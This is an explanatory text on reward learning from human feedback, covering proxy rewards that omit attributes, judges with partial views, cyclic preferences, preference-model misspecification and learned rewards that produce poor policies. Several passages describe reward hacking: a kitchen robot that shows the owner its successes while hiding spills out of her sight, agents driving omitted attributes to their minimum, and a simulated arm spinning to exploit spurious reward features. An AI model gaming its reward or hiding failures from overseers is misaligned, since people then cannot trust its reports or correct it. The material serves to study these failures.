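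In the 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues measured how much data the robot needed to learn a feature. The robot received 27 numbers giving the positions of its joints and nearby objects. Four traces were enough for it to learn simple features, such as distance from the table or the laptop, but more complicated features needed more. When the network also received the orientation of the robot's hand, it learned accidental correlations, so the main results use either positions or orientations but not both.

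They then compared the method with a deep network that learned the reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third, and the baseline network also received the two known features. The method got up to ten traces, and the baseline got up to ten demonstrations. A demonstration averaged 61 positions and a trace 31, so the baseline had more data. The rewards built on taught features were still closer to the true reward at every amount of data. They also improved steadily with more traces, while the baseline's rewards did not improve steadily with more demonstrations.

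The advantage was smaller when the robot started with no features. For rewards with one, two or three features, the baseline got up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The other method got up to ten traces per feature and only one, two or three demonstrations to learn how to combine the features. The baseline learned the single-feature reward well once it had enough demonstrations, but it did worse on the other two.

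Those traces came from experts. Twelve people new to the method also taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their traces still led to better rewards than the baseline learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot when only one feature was missing, but the method had no reliable advantage when novices taught every feature. The mouse may be part of the reason, since several participants found it frustrating.

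All the participants had a technical background, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach. In a real home, people would first have to work out which feature the robot was missing. Some concerns, such as comfort, may also be too abstract to demonstrate by moving an arm.

Teaching can only add features that the robot could compute from its existing inputs, so the kitchen robot would still need a sensor for the cup's weight or contents.

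### Designing features before the robot acts

Pushes and demonstrations require a robot that is already moving, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) build the features and the reward before the agent acts. Two language models, one in the role of a person with a stake in the task and the other in the role of a facilitator, generate a discussion of what people might want. They identify which of those things the available observations can measure and write each one as a short program. For pandemic rules, the features might include the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the current rules and hospital capacity.

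The system then makes up trajectories, without simulating them, by picking a plausible total for each feature at random. It asks which of two combinations of totals is better, for example few critical cases under long, strict lockdowns or more cases under looser rules. The two combinations differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier, and the system selects the pairs whose answers are most uncertain. It uses the answers to fit a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum becomes the reward.

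Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, with two true rewards for each. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). In one insulin task, a reward function that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27. The method scored 0.85 when a language model used the same description to answer the comparisons. The method also did better in nearly all the other tests, but it did worse in one traffic task and needed many more calls to a language model.

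In other tests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to decide the comparisons, and the method matched or beat methods that learned from real trajectories. These results deserve more caution. The true reward couldn't score made-up trajectories, so they fitted a substitute to the true ranking of the 500 trajectories they also used for evaluation.

They have not tried the method with human judges, who may struggle to compare trajectories that could never happen. The features also depend on what the agent can observe. For the kitchen robot, the two language models might well mention spilled coffee, but the reward could not include it if no sensor detects fullness or spills. The designer could at least notice the gap before the robot carried any coffee.

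### When the agent can trade away what the reward omits

The damage is limited in the kitchen robot's case because the robot cannot change how many cups are full. The result can be worse when an agent's actions affect what its reward leaves out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world described by several attributes, all of which a person wants more of. Resources are limited, so past some point an agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's proxy reward increases with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

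Take two attributes, x and y, that share 10 units of a resource. Neither can fall below zero, and the person's true reward is √x + √y. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives 4.47. The proxy counts only x, so the agent keeps moving resources from y to x:

| x | y | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The agent helps at first because x was scarce. It then continues past the best split and ends at 3.16, lower than where it started, even though the proxy rises at each step.

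Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy reward, so the state would not be final.

How much this matters depends on how low the true reward is when y reaches its minimum. In the example, y stops at zero and the true reward can't fall below 3.16. If the true reward were instead −e^(−x) − e^(−y), still with x + y at most 10, the best split would give about −0.01. The agent would end up with about −20 if y could fall to −3, and about −148 if y could fall to −5.

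A second theorem gives the condition for losses without limit. For any level of true reward, the possible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute brings true reward to or below any given level, however low, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, this result is not guaranteed. With a true reward of x + y, for example, the agent can keep moving resources from y to x, lowering y without limit, while the total stays at 10.

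The theorems also assume that the agent optimises its proxy completely, while real training may stop much earlier. In the example, stopping at x = 5 would have been ideal, but the proxy does not indicate when to stop.

One possible remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine in their model is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the other attributes correctly. But the agent would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

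Alternatively, a person can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. At x = 1 and y = 9, a small increase in x adds about three times as much to the true reward as the same increase in y, so the proxy should count x. When x reaches 5, the two matter equally, and the person should stop the agent. This method guarantees improvement only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and never reduces an omitted attribute without putting the resources to use. If an agent might destroy a lot of y to gain a tiny amount of x, the best choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

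Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each interval, the person chooses a new pair of attributes for the proxy, the ones that currently matter most and least, and the agent holds everything else constant. This works only if the person can see every attribute and knows how much each one matters.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

So far, the owner has known more than the reward model. Now suppose the model receives both speed and fullness, but the owner waits in the living room. She sees how quickly a cup arrives but not how full it is, and any spills happen in the hallway. If she assumes nothing spilled, she rates every fast trip at 2.

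The reward model has the right inputs and could represent the true reward, but it learns to give 2 to fast trips with full cups, because that is what she told it. When half of the cups are full, the results are as follows:

| Owner knows about spills | Model knows whether the cup is full | Learned policy | True reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fast only with empty cups | 1 |
| Yes | No | Always slow | 0 |
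| No | Yes | Always fast | −1 |
| No | No | Always fast | −1 |

Missing information does more harm here when the judge lacks it than when the model does. More ratings from her would only reinforce the mistake, and estimating β wouldn't reveal it, because she consistently prefers fast trips and the model can fit that preference perfectly.

The owner could allow for what she can't see. Suppose the robot initially hurries with every empty cup and a third of the full ones, so that a quarter of its fast trips end in a spill. If she knows this, she rates each fast trip at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−4) = 0.5, which is correct on average for this robot. But 0.5 is more than a slow trip earns, so training makes the robot hurry with every cup. Half of its fast trips now spill coffee and their true average is −1, while the fitted reward still gives them 0.5.

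Her caution also rewards the robot for letting her see its successes. Suppose it can go through the living room, where she can see that the floor stays dry, but the longer route reduces the reward for a fast trip with an empty cup from 2 to 1. She rates such a trip at 1 and a fast trip down the hallway at 0.5. A robot trained on these ratings takes empty cups through the living room and rushes full ones down the hallway, where she can't see the spills.

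If she works this out and the designer refits the model to her new ratings, the reward for fast trips down the hallway drops to −4. The robot then carries full cups slowly but still takes the longer route with empty ones, so it averages 0.5 per trip instead of 1. A camera in the hallway would let her rate each trip correctly and make the detour unnecessary, but a larger reward model would not.

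## What is lost when preferences are reduced to a single score?

Even with a camera in the hallway or a larger network, the reward model would still have to reduce all its information about a trip to one number, and fitting it would still require assuming a particular relationship between those numbers and people's choices.

Suppose the robot bakes one cake for three people who share a house. Each of them has a consistent ranking:

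| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Apple | Banana | Carrot |
| Noah | Banana | Carrot | Apple |
| Omar | Carrot | Apple | Banana |

Mia and Omar prefer apple to banana, Mia and Noah prefer banana to carrot, and Noah and Omar prefer carrot to apple. If the designer pools equal numbers of comparisons from each person without recording names, apple beats banana, banana beats carrot and carrot beats apple, each two-thirds of the time. The pooled data are circular even though none of the three people has circular preferences.

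The Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle. Its best fit here gives all three cakes the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair. At the best fit, each cake's predicted win rates must have the same total as its actual win rates. Apple beats banana 2/3 of the time and carrot 1/3 of the time, a total of 1. Equal scores predict 1/2 and 1/2, which also total 1, and the same is true for the other two cakes. This best fit is unique, apart from adding a constant to every score. Its loss is log 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted 2/3 for the preferred cake in each pair would have a loss of 0.637, and the difference is approximation error.

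Equal scores are a reasonable summary in one sense, since every cake has one first, one second and one third place. But they don't show that, whichever cake the robot bakes, two of the three people would prefer the same other cake.

A single person can also have circular preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a renter may choose the cheaper of two flats unless the rents are close, in which case she chooses the larger. If a small flat costs £900, a medium one £950 and a large one £1,000, she prefers medium to small and large to medium because those rents are close, but small to large because it is £100 cheaper.

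### Hidden context and the Borda count

The names missing from the cake data are an example of hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this term for any information that affects people's judgements but that the reward model does not receive. The fullness of the cup was hidden context when the robot could not detect it. Another example is the criterion each judge used, when some judges looked for helpful responses and others for harmless ones and the data set does not record which.

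A Bradley–Terry model fit to pairwise comparisons provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. This is because fitting the model makes each option's predicted wins match its actual wins, and an option can have more predicted wins than another only if its score is higher. The proof assumes that every pair is equally common and that the model can give each option any score.

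One of their examples has three options, whose value differs from judge to judge. The fitted scores follow from their numbers, with c set to zero:

| Option | Value to judges | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% | 1.03 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% | 0 |

Response a has the highest average value, and 60 per cent of judges prefer it to each of the others. But b gets the highest score because 90 per cent of judges prefer it to c. If the developers had compared only a and b, a would have scored 0.41 higher. The response that training favours can therefore depend on which other responses the developers include in the data, even unpopular ones.

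Judges can also take advantage of this by misreporting their preferences. Suppose some of the judges who like a best, making up slightly more than 10 per cent of all judges, falsely claim to prefer c to b. Then b wins fewer than 80 per cent of its comparisons with c, and a gets the top score. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward such misreporting.

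### Comparisons do not record how much people care

In another of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks its users which answers they prefer. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers an answer's value by 1 point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 20 points for the rest. The average value rises by 3.2 points. But an answer with the information loses 80 per cent of its comparisons with an answer without it, so its fitted score is 1.39 lower and the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

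Comparisons alone don't contain enough information to determine which option has the higher average value, so a better fitting method would not solve the problem in general. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone and half of the judges prefer option b. Option b might be worth 3 to those who prefer it and −1 to the others, for an average of 1. It might instead be worth 1 to those who prefer it and −3 to the others, for an average of −1. The comparisons are the same in both cases, although b is better than a on average in the first and worse in the second.

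The ranking does match average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. If everyone used the same scale, asking people for numerical ratings instead of comparisons would also recover the average, as it did for the cups. But ratings give more influence to people with extreme preferences. That would help low-income students in this example, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous elsewhere.

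### A distribution of scores

Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If A has a mean of 2 and B a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 92 per cent of judges prefer A. If A's standard deviation is 3 instead, the prediction drops to 63 per cent, so the model can represent a response that is better on average but divides opinion. Another version outputs a probability for each of ten score levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats the reward as a probability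 distribution and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic, some labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Because the prompts often revealed which criterion had been used, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

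| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful response preferred | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten levels, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the distribution, so it is low if even a small part of the distribution is low. Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts are often helpful, which gives them a good average score but a wide spread. The wide spread lowers their cautious score.

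The distributions also show that something is missing. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels, 77 per cent with harmlessness labels, and only 53 per cent with both. As with β for the robot arm, a low figure doesn't identify what is missing.

These tests measured which existing responses the reward models preferred, without using the models to train a chatbot. Relabelling also made the hidden context stronger than it was in the original data. Another drawback is that caution lowers the score of any response people disagree about, whether it is an answer about weapons or a dry joke.

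A distribution of scores also doesn't record who gave each score. If each person gives 3 points to their favourite cake, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, every cake gets one 3, one 2 and one 1. The three distributions are identical, so comparing independent draws from them again predicts an even split for every pair.

### A score for each objective or group

A designer who knows who made each comparison can train a separate reward model for each of Mia, Noah and Omar, and each model can fit that person's comparisons perfectly. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only if they know which criterion each judge used.

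Keeping separate scores postpones the decision about how to combine them. Averaging the three people's scores produces a tie between the cakes, and the robot can still bake only one. A chatbot that answers one student at a time may not need to combine them. It could mention Pell Grants only to low-income students, as long as it knew which students those were.

If nobody recorded the groups, an algorithm can try to infer them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied language models, whose choices can also be circular. They fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own consistent ranking, instead of treating the cycles as random noise around one ranking. They found that a language model's overall preferences often combined several different rankings. This matters for any reward model that developers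 fit to a language model's comparisons.

Pooled comparisons don't always determine the groups, however. Take two households of two people:

| Household | One person's ranking | The other person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| East | Banana, apple, carrot | Carrot, apple, banana |
| West | Apple, banana, carrot | Carrot, banana, apple |

In both households, every comparison splits evenly. Apple is everyone's second choice in East and banana is everyone's second choice in West, but the pooled comparisons are identical, so no method could tell from them which cake is the compromise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a more general result, that identifying different types of judge requires rankings of at least three responses. Inferring a mixture of rankings from pairs alone therefore requires further assumptions, such as how many rankings the mixture contains.

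### Comparing responses without scoring them

A pairwise preference model takes two responses at once and predicts which one a judge would choose. It doesn't need to score each response separately, so it can predict 2/3 for every pair in the cake cycle.

The General Preference Model, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes it, uses a pairwise score that changes sign when the two responses swap places. One way to build such a score is to give each response two numbers instead of one and calculate

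s(A, B) = A₁B₂ − A₂B₁.

With apple at (1, 0), banana at (−1, 1) and carrot at (0, −1), the score is 1 for apple against banana, banana against carrot, and carrot against apple. Multiplying each score by 0.69 and applying the logistic function gives about 2/3 for each comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes modelling the part of people's preferences that fits a ranking separately from the part that is cyclic.

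Without a score, the policy has no reward to maximize. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead treats training as a game between two policies. Each proposes a response, and the pairwise model gives the chance that a judge prefers one to the other. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. In the cake example, the equilibrium policy bakes each cake a third of the time. A robot that always baked apple would lose to one that always baked carrot in two comparisons out of three.

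The results can differ from those of a single score even when preferences contain no cycle. In the example with options a, b and c, the equilibrium is always to choose a, since 60 per cent of judges prefer it to either alternative, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit favours b. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that researchers have mainly studied versions that also keep the policy close to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

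*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) instead proposes storing the comparisons as a network of weighted links between responses. It argues that this network and the Nash approach both preserve circular preferences that a single score would erase. It also reports the original argument for the Nash approach, that an equilibrium can produce more varied responses than training on a reward.

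A pairwise model does not measure how good any single response is. It therefore provides no reward to add up over the steps of an episode, and the best policy depends on the policies it is compared with. It also does not measure how strongly people hold their preferences. If 80 per cent of users prefer an answer that leaves out Pell Grants, the equilibrium policy leaves them out too, however strongly the other users want them included.

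### Is one number enough?

Researchers have also argued about whether a single number is enough for any intelligent agent. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the reward should be a vector, with a separate number for each objective.

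Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted combinations leave out some good compromises. Suppose the kitchen robot has three routines:

| Routine | Speed | Tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 10 | 0 |
| Fussy | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, at least one of the rushed and fussy routines always scores 5 or more, while the balanced routine scores 4. An owner who wants some of both would choose the balanced routine, but no weights give it the highest score.

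The strongest defense of a single reward is that it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Scoring each routine by the lower of its two numbers, for example, ranks the balanced routine first. More generally, any consistent ranking of a finite list of outcomes can be written as one number per outcome. That includes rankings that put safety first and use speed only to break ties, which Vamplew and colleagues give as an example of something no single number can represent. Their example holds when safety varies continuously, such as when policies differ in their chance of causing an injury. No finite weight on safety is then large enough to outweigh every gain in speed. Bowling and colleagues' conditions, described earlier, determine which goals a single Markov reward can represent.

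Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument for cases where priorities change. An agent that has learned about speed and tidiness separately still has to rank its options before it can act, but if its owner starts to care more about tidiness, they can revise the ranking and the agent can adjust right away. An agent that has seen only the combined score would have to learn again. Separate scores also help people see which trade-off the agent made when something goes wrong.

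Vamplew and colleagues also consider an objection from biology. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, but it has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. An agent trained on one reward might develop separate objectives in the same way. They accept that this is conceivable, but think it is more practical to build the objectives in than to wait for an agent to develop them.

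Safety is another point of dispute. Silver and colleagues imagined that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even set up a company, which they took as a sign of how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues think the example shows the danger of pursuing one quantity without limit. But having several objectives is not automatically safer, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes applies even if the proxy has many attributes. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not guarantee control over a superhuman system. They make a good case for keeping objectives separate while people are still deciding between them, but their case that intelligence requires separate objectives is weaker.

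### When the link from score to choice is wrong

Even if everyone shares one scale, the accuracy of the fitted scores depends on how differences in score turn into choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that fitting recovers the true scores when people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If they choose in some other way, the fitted scores can be in the right order but have the wrong gaps between them.

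Suppose people compare each response with a baseline worth 0, and the chance that they choose the response is 1/2 plus a tenth of its value. A response worth 2 then wins 70 per cent of the time, and a response worth 4 wins 90 per cent. The Bradley–Terry fit gives them scores of 0.85 and 2.20, so the better response scores 2.6 times as high although it is worth only twice as much. Suppose a policy can then produce either a certain 2 or a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of 4 and otherwise 0. The gamble is worth only 1.8 on average, but its average fitted score is 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the certain option, so training favours the gamble.

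*Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested this kind of mismatch in control tasks, using a linear link where the algorithms assumed a logistic one. Most existing methods did much worse than with the correct link. The paper's own method relies on which option people prefer, not how often they prefer it, and its performance hardly changed. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) does not fix the shape of the link in advance. Both methods still assume a single underlying score, so neither can represent the cake cycle.

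The Bradley–Terry assumption can be checked because it requires that, for any three responses b, c and d, the log-odds of b over d equal the log-odds of b over c plus those of c over d. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example that badly violates this condition. Judges choose b over c 36 per cent of the time and c over d 6 per cent of the time, so b should beat d in about 3 per cent of comparisons, but it wins 98 per cent. When a fourth response, a, is included, the log-odds favour a and b over c and d on average, but the best fit gives c and d the higher average score. The numbers are artificial, but they show that a poor fit can reverse which group of responses training rewards.

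### Small errors in a model of human choice

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a form of noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often but sometimes make random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, such as undervaluing distant rewards and overestimating their control over chance events. Most of the theory about these systematic mistakes concerns rewards learned from demonstrations, so it applies only indirectly to comparisons.

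Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward. Their first theorem shows that it may not when actions vary continuously. For any data set, any assumed model and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person within that limit whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof makes the person unusually likely to take the precise actions in the data. This narrow spike in probability barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but it can determine which reward best fits the data.

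They consider such a person unlikely in practice, and also prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model.

The error in the human model is the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person meets. The result requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least an amount c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. When this condition holds, halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

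In their experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning the task, and used demonstrations from ten real people who played a spacecraft-landing game. But each experiment had only one number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. They also found a simple navigation problem in which the log-concavity condition fails.

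Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between rewards in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Changing the scores of two actions from 0.01 and 0 to 0 and 0.01 barely moves the reward but reverses the choice between them. Changing the scores from 1 and 0 to 100 and 0 moves the reward much further and leaves the choice the same. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of human behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

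In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the right optimal policies if the person takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. But the learner is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if it is wrong about nothing except how noisy the person is. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no such tolerance. Assuming the wrong discount factor removes the guarantee for all the standard models, although they expect a nearly correct one to give similar policies.

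Careful judges don't necessarily make the problem smaller. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a judge who overrates one action by δ. It assumes that the trained policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(αv), where v is the value the judge gives that action and a larger α means less noise. The mistake then multiplies the odds of the overrated action by e^(αδ). If δ is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 when α is 1 and about 22,000 when α is 20.

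The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys the product in the flashier package because she couldn't properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she could assess both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot learns something close to the opposite of what she wants. But some wrong assumptions about the options do much less damage than others, so a designer who is unsure what the shopper could assess may be able to choose an assumption that would do less harm if it were wrong.

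## What does a more expressive reward model cost in data?

With the right assumptions about how people choose, a designer still has to pick a function class for the reward model. A richer class can remove approximation error, for example by letting the reward for speed depend on what is in the cup. But the designer then has to estimate more parameters from the same judgements, which usually raises estimation error.

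Suppose the kitchen robot carries ten kinds of cup equally often. A fast trip is worth 1.5 with five of them and 0.5 with the other five. The noise in the owner's ratings has a standard deviation of 2. A simple model learns one value for all fast trips. The best such value is 1, which is wrong by 0.5 for every cup, so the model's squared error can't fall below 0.25. A richer model learns a separate value for each kind of cup and has no approximation error, but it estimates each value from only a tenth of the ratings.

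| Ratings (n) | Simple model's squared error (0.25 + 4/n) | Richer model's squared error (40/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 144 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With fewer than 144 ratings, the simple model is more accurate on average, even though it can't represent the true reward.

### How the error grows with the number of features

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied RLHF when the true reward is a weighted sum of d features. They measured how far the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. Apart from logarithmic factors and a cost for keeping the policy close to its starting point, the shortfall grows in proportion to

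√(d/n),

where n is the number of comparisons. Their proof uses results from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's 2023 analysis of RLHF. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many to keep the error the same.

For the 20 yes-or-no factors from earlier, a linear model has 20 weights to learn from comparisons, since the constant cancels out. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 takes 2,000 comparisons. Adding the product of every pair of factors raises this to 21,000, and a full table needs about 105 million. The formula leaves out constants, so only the ratios between these numbers are meaningful.

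Nika and colleagues find that if the true reward is not linear in the features, RLHF's bound has an additional constant term for the approximation error.

### Rare comparisons and pessimism

The bound also depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons separate the features. If every fast trip in the data has an empty cup and every slow trip a full one, no number of comparisons between them will show whether the owner cares about speed or fullness.

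Poor coverage is especially harmful because training maximizes the score, and the highest score may be a mistake. Suppose the robot has one usual route and 100 unusual ones. The owner would prefer each unusual route to the usual one only 10 per cent of the time, and she has compared each with it once. About ten unusual routes will have won their only comparison. If the reward model scores each route separately, the best fit gives these ten the highest possible scores because they have never lost. A policy trained on those scores takes one of these routes, although the owner would prefer the usual route 90 per cent of the time. Thousands more comparisons between the usual route and another common one wouldn't correct this.

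A pessimistic method gives each option the lowest score still plausible given the data. A route the owner prefers only 5 per cent of the time would win a single comparison one time in 20. One win is therefore weak evidence, and a pessimistic robot stays on the usual route. If it requires 95 per cent confidence, an unusual route has to win its first five comparisons before the robot prefers it. A route with a true win rate of 10 per cent wins all five once in 100,000 attempts.

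Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed a pessimistic version of RLHF, and Nika and colleagues note that pessimism reduces the harm from poor coverage in that setting. The drawback is that the robot will ignore a better route until it has enough evidence. A narrower function class can also help. If the model scores routes by their length and number of doors, a comparison of two routes is evidence about all the others.

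### Many rewards fit the same data

Some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. Suppose an algorithm infers the reward in the corridor with the puddle from an expert's walk straight to the charger. The walk is optimal whether the puddle's reward is −1 or 0, so more demonstrations of the same walk can't distinguish the two.

The difference matters if the corridor changes. Suppose a builder adds a detour around the puddle that takes one step longer.

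| Reward for the puddle | Return from the direct route | Return from the detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.20 | 7.29 | Detour |
| 0 | 8.10 | 7.29 | Direct |

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. They point out that this ambiguity matters less if the aim is only to imitate the expert. In the original corridor, for example, either reward produces the right walk. The ambiguity matters much more if the aim is to learn what the expert wants. They also cite earlier work showing that observations from several environments can reduce it. Watching whether the expert takes the detour would help in the same way.

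Their analysis covers rewards inferred from behaviour. Comparisons can answer some of the same questions. For example, the designer could ask the expert to compare a dry cell with the puddle. But comparisons can also leave gaps, as they did when the owner had rated every kind of trip except a fast one with a full cup.

### Accurate reward models that produce poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues showed how badly this can turn out. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program with access to the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task. The reward models were neural networks, and their inputs contained all the information needed to determine the true reward.

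| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the poor policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward. The reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the learned reward was at fault.

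In the feeding task, most training runs moved the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, but the true reward depends on the distance between them. Because both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, the test comparisons hardly distinguished them. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance rises but the signed difference keeps falling, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

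In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs included joint angles and joint speeds, neither of which affects the true reward. Tien and colleagues call these distractor features. High speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training data, so the model assigned it a small bonus. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin, reaching speeds far beyond those in the data and collecting a large reward from the model. Its performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors the researchers removed.

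Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, where the model had misused a relevant feature. A larger network didn't reliably help either. In the scratching task, the policy still failed after the researchers added data, enlarged the network, removed the distractors and made the comparisons error-free. The policy improved dramatically once they added a single input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. The network could have computed this from its other inputs, but it hadn't learned to.

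Accuracy on unseen comparisons was a poor guide to these failures. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data, which had 98.5 per cent. The unseen comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training data, but the policies behaved in ways that data did not cover.

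*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and relates it to a failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. A policy can make this mistake even when its reward is correct, so a better reward model would not prevent every failure of this kind.

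### Direct preference optimization

Designers can also train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, direct preference optimization (DPO), in 2023. It starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy.

In this formula, β sets the cost of moving away from the starting policy (and has nothing to do with the β that measured how well a robot's features explained a person). If any policy is allowed, the best one gives each response y the probability

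π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

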